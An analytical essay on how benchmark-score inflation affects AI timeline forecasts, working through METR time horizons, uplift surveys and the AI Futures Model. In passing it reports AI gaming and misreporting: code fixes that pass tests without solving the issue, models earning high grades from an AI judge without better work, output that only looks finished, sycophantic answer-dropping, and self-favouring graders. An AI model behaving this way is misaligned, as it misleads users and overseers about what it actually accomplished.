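Part of the gap between scores and results is inflation in the strict sense. This includes memorized answers, as well as fixes that pass the tests but don't resolve the issue or that break something else. METR's maintainers also rejected such fixes. Hong and colleagues likewise list training to the benchmark as one of several causes of the gap, and compare it to coaching a student for the SAT. Forecasters should discount scores for this inflation, and whether it grows depends on how developers train models and how testers grade them.

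Unstated quality standards are a borderline case. SWE-bench was never meant to test whether code follows a project's conventions, so a high score for ugly code still accurately measures what the benchmark tests. This part of the gap could close quickly, because once a grader can recognize good code, developers can train models on its grades. The improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 came largely from code quality. But models might instead learn to get high grades without writing better code, as they did with the AI judge of freelance work.

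Even when a benchmark score isn't inflated, a model may do worse on real work because it lacks context. In 2025, Epoch AI gave the example of email, which models could already write well. To answer a message about a job, a model would have to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. To follow up on a project, it would have to know what two people agreed in an unrecorded conversation. Supplying this context would mean recording much more of working life, which would create privacy and security problems. Better models alone won't remove this obstacle, although they can ask questions and search the files they are allowed to see. This is a reason to expect useful automation later than benchmark scores imply, and perhaps in jumps as companies give models more access to their systems.

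Reliability matters for a similar reason. A 50% time horizon may be accurate, but few employers want work that fails half the time. On METR's early-2026 curve, a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success shrinks to less than a minute at 99%, though there are too few data at such high success rates to trust the exact number. People also fail often. In METR's original timings, they succeeded on only about half of the one-hour tasks, partly because some gave up or lacked the right expertise. A forecaster should choose the success rate that the milestone requires. Discounting the 50% horizon as well would count unreliability twice.

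Benchmarks also cover a narrow range of work. Epoch AI notes that a time horizon based on chess would have reached hours or days in the early 1990s, but it would not have shown what else computers could do. By one measure, work that people can do remotely makes up only about 35% of the tasks in the US economy, and software is a small part of that. Narrow coverage is the problem that the Remote Labor Index addresses most directly, and its sharply rising score suggests that models are catching up on some of the work that coding tests leave out.

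Review may become a worse bottleneck before it improves. When AI doubles the amount of code, people have twice as much to check, and a faster model only lengthens the queue. The queue would disappear if companies came to trust AI reviewers, but the automated judge was wrong by a factor of two to three on freelance work. Review could therefore hold back the gains from AI for years, after which they could come quickly. A smooth trend through past productivity data would miss that change.

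Slow adoption depends least on the models, because companies have to buy the tools, change how they work and decide who is responsible for mistakes. These steps delay the effect on profits but don't change how fast the models improve, so a forecaster should add the delay to the date when the ability arrives. The delay could be long for a forecast about the whole economy, but it should be short for a milestone inside an AI company, such as the Automated Coder, because the people who build the model can use it before anyone else.

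## How much timeline models change when inflation is assumed

Timeline models use a handful of inputs to estimate when AI will reach a milestone, and benchmark scores affect only some of those inputs. The same inflation in benchmark scores can therefore change one model's date by years and barely affect another's. The AI Futures Project's model is the best one to examine because its builders publish their inputs and revised their forecasts in April, August and November 2026.

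### Where inflation enters the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model forecasts when a leading company will have an Automated Coder. It tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. A method that gets the same ability from half the computing power doubles effective compute. The original version used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Inflation can affect this estimate through the present horizon, its doubling time, or the horizon the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder requires.

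AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed two of these inputs in April, and the forecasts moved by about a year and a half.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, Daniel Kokotajlo | 5.5 months | 4 months |
| Doubling time, Eli Lifland | 5.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 80% horizon required, Kokotajlo | 3 years | 1 year |
| Median date, Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
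| Median date, Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 |

The doubling time fell because METR's expanded task suite showed a faster trend and new models matched it. Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

Simple arithmetic shows roughly how much each change mattered. The best public models of early 2026 had an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, a three-year horizon is 12 doublings away, which takes 66 months at the old doubling time and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings and leaves 41.5 months. The faster doubling time shortens the forecast by 18 months, and the lower requirement shortens it by about 6 more. The full model gives earlier dates than this, probably because it assumes that progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

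If inflated scores make the present horizon four times too long and the requirement is in true working time, the forecaster must add two doublings, or 8 months. If inflation accounts for a quarter of the horizon's growth, the true doubling time is 5.3 months and the forecast date is 14 months later. If it accounts for half, the wait doubles.

Some evidence suggests that inflation may be fairly steady on the tasks that matter most to this milestone. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are a half or a third as long as METR's, and he says this gap doesn't seem to be growing rapidly. A constant factor of two or three delays the date by 4 to 6 months. Part of the gap, however, probably comes from harder work rather than inflation.

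The delay also depends on whether the trend is speeding up. Forecasters disagree strongly about this, and Lifland and colleagues consider it one of the main weaknesses of using horizons. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the 41.5 months shrink to about 27. A present horizon that is four times too long then adds only 2.5 months instead of 8, because the extra doublings come at the end, when they are quick. So a forecaster who expects acceleration has less reason to worry about constant inflation, but has to consider whether inflation produced the apparent acceleration.

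### A high requirement already contains a discount

Few programming tasks take a year, but a forecaster might still require a one-year horizon of an Automated Coder because replacing a whole team means managing very long projects. Or the forecaster might expect an AI that passes year-long test tasks to be reliable only on much shorter real ones. In that case, the requirement already includes a discount, and discounting the scores as well would count the same doubt twice.

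Kokotajlo's revision suggests that his requirement did contain one. The work of software engineers had not changed by a factor of three between December and April. He lowered his estimate of the measured horizon an Automated Coder would need because he had seen what a model with a horizon of about 12 hours could do.

A forecaster can offset even growing inflation by requiring a longer horizon. Suppose that an Automated Coder needs a true horizon of 500 hours, about three working months, and that from now on a quarter of the measured growth is inflation. The true horizon then doubles every 5.3 months and grows from 1.5 hours to 500 in about 45 months. By that time the measured horizon is about 3,460 hours, or 1.7 working years. A forecaster who requires 1.7 years and extends the uncorrected measured trend therefore gets the right date. If the same forecaster also lengthens the doubling time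 to 5.3 months, the forecast becomes 60 months, which is 15 months too long.

More generally, let $h$ be today's horizon, $T$ the true horizon needed and $R$ the measured horizon that the forecaster requires. If today's horizon is accurate, the requirement covers an inflated share of future growth equal to

$$f = 1-\frac{\log(T/h)}{\log(R/h)}$$

If 500 true hours are enough, Kokotajlo's old requirement of three years allows for an $f$ of 0.30, and the new one of one year allows for 0.19. If an Automated Coder truly needs to handle year-long projects, the new requirement leaves no allowance for inflation. Forecasters seldom say how much of a requirement reflects the length of real projects and how much reflects distrust of the test, so readers can't tell how much further discounting is justified. They could tell if forecasters stated $T$ and $R$ separately.

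Forecasters may also adjust the date a model produces. Lifland moves the model's dates later to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes. The project's earlier model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, but Lifland's own median was 2030, which Lifland now thinks looks more accurate. This adjustment may already account for benchmark inflation, so discounting one of Lifland's published medians for inflation could count it twice.

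### Two models that handle the gap differently

The earlier model came with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of April 2025, and forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. The project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. One of the model's two methods extended METR's horizon trend. The other, called benchmarks-and-gaps, estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. It then added time for each way real work differed from the benchmark, such as the need to handle large codebases and to work without quick feedback.

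This method accounts for most of the doubt about benchmarks by adding explicit delays. If inflated scores make RE-Bench saturate nine months too early, the final date is also nine months too early, provided the delays stay the same. The error does not compound over the years that follow, because inflation in the RE-Bench scores affects only the time until saturation. But a forecaster who studies the models that saturate RE-Bench will notice what they can't do and estimate longer delays. The method's weakness is that the delays are mostly judgement, with no trend line to check them against.

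AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the *AI 2027* model, put full coding automation three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. That is a bigger change than any reasonable discount for leaked answers would produce.

METR's simpler timelines model has a median date of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research and development tasks, according to Natural 20, an AI newsletter. In this model, the automated share of tasks follows an S-curve as effective compute grows, so equal progress adds equal log-odds. Suppose a forecaster believes AI can already do 50% of the tasks, when it can really do 30%. The distance to 99% is then 5.4 in log-odds instead of 4.6, which makes the wait 18% longer, or about one extra year on a six-year wait. Leaked test answers would cause this error only if the forecaster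 had inferred the 50% from benchmark scores.

### Anchors with different weaknesses

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two anchors to their model alongside the horizon. They were concerned about the strong disagreement over acceleration, and worried that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. One new anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The other is the annualized revenue of the leading AI company. Each forecaster weights the three anchors, and the model combines the results.

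The revenue anchor uses a benchmark index, but inflation in the index mostly cancels out. The forecasters found that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they estimate that the index rises about 15 points a year. If a quarter of those points were inflation, revenue would have grown tenfold for every 11 or so points of real progress. The forecast would not change, because the index would still rise 15 points a year and revenue would still grow tenfold with each 15-point rise. Inflation would make the forecast wrong only if the inflated share changed.

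Revenue can also mislead, because it can rise when a company devotes more of its computers to serving customers or earns a higher margin. Lifland and colleagues note that their method ignores both effects. They also expect growth to slow from Anthropic's tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. The choice of rate matters moderately, since each further tenfold rise in revenue takes 17 months at fivefold annual growth and 14 months at sevenfold. So far there has been no slowdown. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

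Kokotajlo's three anchors gave almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person guessed the inputs for all three. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have subconsciously biased their choices towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland first looked at the results of a simplified uplift model. Benchmark scores also affect all three anchors, because the forecasters used Anthropic's benchmark index to adjust the uplift trend.

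The dates varied far more between the three people than between the three anchors. Their median dates for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, all assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

### The uplift version

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the model extrapolates uplift minus 1. If the present uplift is $U$, an Automated Coder corresponds to $U^*$, and uplift minus 1 doubles every $D$ months, then

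$$\text{wait} = D\,\log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026 to May 2028. If the true uplift is only 1.2, uplift minus 1 starts at 0.2 and the rise takes 33 months. If the present uplift is 2 but the doubling time is 10 months, it takes 42 months.

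Estimates of the present uplift vary widely. METR's trial with software developers gave 1.04 to 1.2, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound. Responses to an April survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. With the other inputs fixed, these estimates give a wait of 13 to 44 months.

The low estimate is probably too low, because developers kept some tasks out of the trial. One developer told METR (2026) that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

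The high estimate could easily be too high. METR's May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR (2026) criticized the survey's sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions, and added that respondents to such surveys struggle to give calibrated figures. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in its survey of AI use. METR (2026) suspects that they had in mind its past findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

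One estimate doesn't rely on self-reports. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) used this figure in several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. In the studies of software output at other firms, the amount of code rose much faster than the number of releases, which is a reason for caution.

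#### Whether biased reports distort the trend

The doubling time also comes largely from self-reports. Anthropic's surveys put coding uplift at 1.25 and then, seven months later, at 4. Uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, which means it doubled every two months. But the later survey followed an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Lifland and colleagues adjusted for this by using the date when Anthropic's usual trend would have reached that model's level, which lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months because other researchers he respects think growth is slower.

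The forecasters accept that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that the trend is still informative "unless the bias has been significantly increasing over time". This is correct if staff overstate the gain (uplift minus 1) by the same factor each time. For example, if they always report three times the true gain, the true uplift rose from 1.08 to 2, and the gain still grew twelvefold.

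A different form of bias could even hide some of the growth. If staff always overstate the whole uplift by a fifth, the true values are 1.04 and 3.3, and the gain grew 56-fold.

A growing bias has the opposite effect. If the first survey was accurate and the second overstated the gain by a factor of three, the true gain grew only fourfold. After the same adjustment for Mythos Preview, the doubling time is about 6 months instead of 3.5. Kokotajlo's choice of 5 months allows for the overstatement having roughly doubled.

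Bias could well have grown, because staff heard more and more about AI speeding up their company's research, and newer models are better at producing work that looks finished before anyone has checked it. METR's survey also found slower growth than Anthropic's did. Its respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The first two figures imply that the gain above 1 doubles in about 7 months, and the last two imply about 20. The value of someone's work isn't the same as coding uplift, and the 2025 figure is a recollection, so these numbers can't replace Anthropic's, but they are a reason to take a 10-month doubling time seriously.

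### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest change to the forecasts in 2026 came from an investigation inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

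The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR included unreleased models.

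METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers.

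Steady inflation would not affect the estimate, because it is a ratio of two slopes. If a share $f_0$ of the earlier growth and a share $f_1$ of the recent growth are inflation, the true acceleration is

$$1.9\times\frac{1-f_1}{1-f_0}$$

If inflation accounts for the same share of earlier and recent growth, the ratio of recent to earlier growth stays at 1.9, whatever that share is. If none of the earlier growth and a quarter of the recent growth is inflation, the true ratio is 1.4. For inflation to explain all of the acceleration, its share would have to have risen from zero to 47% within about a year.

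Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case Anthropic's own figure is more trustworthy. The public data aren't enough to choose between these explanations. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which would normally hide progress.

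### How far the move to 2027 depends on the scores

Five days after METR published its findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This milestone, which is later than the one they used to focus on, is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

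Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also calls the findings strong evidence for shorter timelines if taken at face value, because AI is speeding up research more than expected and improving faster.

The forecasters calculated that if progress is twice as fast and AI causes 80% of the acceleration, AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. (This is consistent with measuring the 80% on a logarithmic scale, since $2^{0.8}$ is 1.74.) The most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI speedup that large by November.

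A moderate amount of new inflation would remove most of this surprise. If a quarter of the recent growth in Anthropic's index is inflation and none of the earlier growth was, the acceleration of 1.4 leaves about 1.3 for AI's contribution. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, an informed forecaster, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for this year. The public benchmark result would then be at the top of Greenblatt's range, and there would be little reason to change a forecast date.

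The inferences built on the estimate are even more sensitive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster researchers must be working for the overall pace of progress to double. Progress comes from computing power as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power to test ideas. If these two inputs matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speedup in methods, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

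If a quarter of the doubled pace is inflation, the true pace is 1.5 times the old one. By the same steps, methods would then have to improve 1.5 to 2 times as fast, and labour would have to speed up about 2 to 4 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cutting the benchmark slope by a quarter therefore roughly halves the implied speed-up. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to the estimate of 10. This gives the higher figure some support, but METR has found this kind of evidence unreliable.

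The forecasters used several methods, some of which rely much less on benchmark scores. The table gives their dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date | What it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | acceleration of 1.7 due to AI |
| Extending AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 | recent pace of progress |
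| Extending the uplift gained per index point | July or December 2027 | index scores and assumed or reported uplift |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 | Anthropic's own classification |
| Extending self-reported uplift | mid-2028 | staff surveys |

Someone who distrusts benchmark scores can set the first three rows aside. The last two rows give late 2027 and mid-2028, which are still earlier than Kokotajlo's August forecast and well before those of his colleagues. So roughly half of Kokotajlo's move to 2027, and more of theirs, holds even if scores are inflated, provided that one company's staff give honest and well-calibrated reports. These two dates also leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make them earlier.

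The redacted evidence could resolve more of this uncertainty than the public index does. METR saw intermediate measures of progress and estimates of how fast training methods were improving, some of which may be much harder to inflate than test scores. METR's conclusion therefore deserves more weight than the 1.9 alone would justify. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how well the acceleration extends to more complex work.

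### How far each assumption moves the date

The table compares these assumptions. The horizon rows start from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, a doubling time of 4 months and a requirement of one working year, which together give a wait of 41.5 months. The uplift rows start from Kokotajlo's inputs and a wait of 21 months. Each row changes only what it lists.

| Assumption | Change | Shift in date (months) |
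|---|---|---|
| **Horizon** | | |
| Present horizon is inflated, requirement is in true hours | 4 times too long | +8 |
| Present horizon is inflated, requirement contains the same inflation | 4 times too long | 0 |
| Company tasks are harder than METR's | horizon 2 to 3 times shorter | +4 to +6 |
| Some of the growth is inflation | one quarter | +14 |
| Much of the growth is inflation | one half | +42 |
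| Automated Coder needs a longer horizon | 1 year to 3 years | +6 |
| Trend speeds up | each doubling 10% shorter | −15 |
| **Uplift** | | |
| Present uplift is lower | 2 to 1.2 | +12 |
| Present uplift is higher | 2 to 4 | −8 |
| Uplift grows more slowly | 5-month to 10-month doubling | +21 |
| Uplift is lower and grows more slowly | both of the above | +44 |
| Automated Coder needs more uplift | 20 to 32 | +4 |
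| **Revenue** | | |
| Revenue grows more slowly | 7-fold to 5-fold a year | +3 per tenfold rise needed |
| **Superhuman AI Researcher, November forecast** | | |
| Staff surveys replace METR's acceleration estimate | February 2027 to mid-2028 | about +16 |
| **Design of the model** | | |
| AI speeds up research less before coding is automated, with other changes | *AI 2027* model to AI Futures Model | +36 to +60 |

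## How benchmark-based forecasts have turned out

If inflated benchmark scores had misled forecasters, their predictions about the world should have come true late or not at all. Forecasts about revenue, work or unsolved problems are a better test of this than forecasts of benchmark scores, because leaked test answers don't affect those outcomes. Inflation raises the scores that decide whether a benchmark forecast was right, so those forecasts can't show whether it misled anyone. For example, someone who predicts that a model will reach 80% on a coding test is right when one does, even if it memorized half the answers.

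### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
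| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The largest miss was on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking contests, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some forecasters thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast of 88% was too high. Some people had forecast a high score because they expected developers to tune their models for the benchmark. If that tuning had inflated scores more, their forecasts would have been more accurate. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down, since other analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10%. But OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found serious faults in about 16% of the tasks, so a model could not honestly have scored 88%.

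People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted scores on these benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about timelines by decades, because one of them thinks scores are weak evidence of progress towards human-level AI.

Other forecasts of scores were much too low. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the set had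 only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months, including Todd's own as a LEAP panellist. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. The 94% is not a fair comparison, because Epoch AI had by then repaired or removed 42% of the problems. The 40% came before the repairs, so his forecast was too low even on the original test.

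Todd traces part of this error to thinking in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step in ability as one from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%.

On 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was just under five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. That forecast looked too low within weeks, because Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, which left ten months for a single doubling. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is well above the January forecast but far below the March one. Cotra had also predicted a top score of 169 on Epoch AI's capability index, and Claude Fable 5.2 has reached 174.

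In a 2022 tournament, experts and especially superforecasters underestimated scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These underestimates aren't evidence against score inflation, and could even be a result of it. Developers later began training on material that resembled such tests, so a forecaster who had predicted real ability perfectly might still have forecast too low a score.

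### Forecasts about the world

| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% |
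| Large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026 | none | none |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | about 2054 | 2026 |

The revenue forecasts were too low, whereas inflated benchmark scores would be expected to make them too high. The first row comes from the AI Digest survey, whose participants were unusually confident about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet their median revenue forecast was only about half the true figure. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer on the five benchmarks, compared with 58% on revenue.

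Cotra took the same survey and was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. If benchmark scores made AI look more useful than it is, scores should have exceeded her forecasts and revenue should have fallen short of them.

Revenue is still an imperfect test, because many participants who explained their forecasts had extended past revenue growth without using benchmark scores. Their forecasts were too low, but that doesn't show that benchmark scores predict revenue.

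The share of work tasks that AI assists is also an imperfect test, because it measures how often people use AI, not how much AI helps them. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP and employment so far, so the lack of them doesn't show that benchmark scores misled anyone. Inflated scores and slow adoption would both help explain why large effects haven't appeared.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this view, with revenue as a possible exception. That exception removes most of the support, because the survey's only other questions about the world covered public concern, which doesn't measure usefulness, and OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median participant gave only a 30% chance that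 OpenAI would raise its biological and chemical risk level to "high", but it did. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts much help.

#### The open mathematics problem

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carried a $1 million prize, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast, though validating the solution could take several years. AI also settled other long-standing problems in 2026, including VP ≠ VNP, for which it produced a computer-checked proof, so the forecast was too late even if mathematicians find a flaw in the Millennium solution.

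Later forecasts were also too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median LEAP expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035. That question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it could stay open for years.

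Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. In effect, he discounted the benchmark because success on it might not carry over to research, and the discount was much too large. This is the clearest failure of a discount in the record, but it comes from a subject in which a computer can check the answer, so it provides little evidence about work that is harder to judge.

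### How events compare with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made dated predictions about both benchmarks and the world, so readers can check whether real-world developments fell behind the predictions while benchmark scores kept up. Two of the forecasters, Lifland and Kokotajlo, graded their own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development predicted for one year after the scenario appeared would take about 18 months.

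The results varied widely:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, when they had predicted 85%.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted.
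- OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after companies reached that value in the scenario.
- AI sped up software research less than they had predicted, mainly because they had overestimated how much it was already helping in early 2025.

The last item best fits the argument that benchmark scores are inflated. Time horizons were roughly on schedule while AI's help to researchers was well behind, as one would expect if the forecasters had read too much into test scores. But revenue was ahead of schedule and SWE-bench scores were behind, which is the opposite pattern.

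By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. It's hard to tell how much of this increase was real, because they had also changed their method, dropping the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and some predictions about computing power. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. Todd reports that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company. The largest error was again in public concern about AI, which had hardly risen in the poll Lifland and colleagues used. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects, which had not happened.

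In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. That comparison relies on METR's assessment of Anthropic, so inflation could have affected it.

A pace below 100% doesn't necessarily mean the forecasters expected too much. When they published the scenario, they described 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, so they thought it more likely than not that events would move more slowly than in the scenario.

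### A short record with one big surprise

Most of these forecasts cover less than two years, and many were too low for the same reason. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Several low forecasts in a row may therefore reflect one surprise, and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

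Scores could have been considerably inflated despite a surprise like that. Suppose forecasters expected ability to rise by 1 unit a year, and scores rose by 2 units, a quarter of which was inflation. Ability would still have risen by 1.5 units, so real-world events would have come sooner than the forecasters expected, even though the scores exaggerated progress by a third. The record is good evidence that forecasters as a group did not expect too much, but it can't show that inflation was small.

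How accurate forecasts appear also depends on whose are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the most prominent public predictions about AI. Five had been settled by September 2026, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The sample is tiny and made up of deliberately bold claims, and a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss.

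Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. A forecaster who relied on their statements would have needed to discount them for this optimism, but not for contaminated benchmarks. Surveys such as LEAP and the AI Digest's are better evidence than either collection, because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers.

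### Findings about language models that expired

Arguments for discounting benchmark scores often cite experiments in which a model failed at something simple or relied on a shortcut. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) checked how long such results stay true. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend and compared the effect in September 2026 with the one in the original paper. They counted a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained.

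| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

Most of the findings that no longer hold described failures, such as miscounting letters, overlooking facts in the middle of a long document, or dropping a correct answer when a user objected. In 2023, for example, 55% of the references ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake. Recent models given the same prompts rarely invent references.

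Some weaknesses have faded but not disappeared, including the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that A is B can't say what B is. The findings that lasted mostly concern preferences and judgment. For example, models that grade answers now favour their own more strongly than in the original study.

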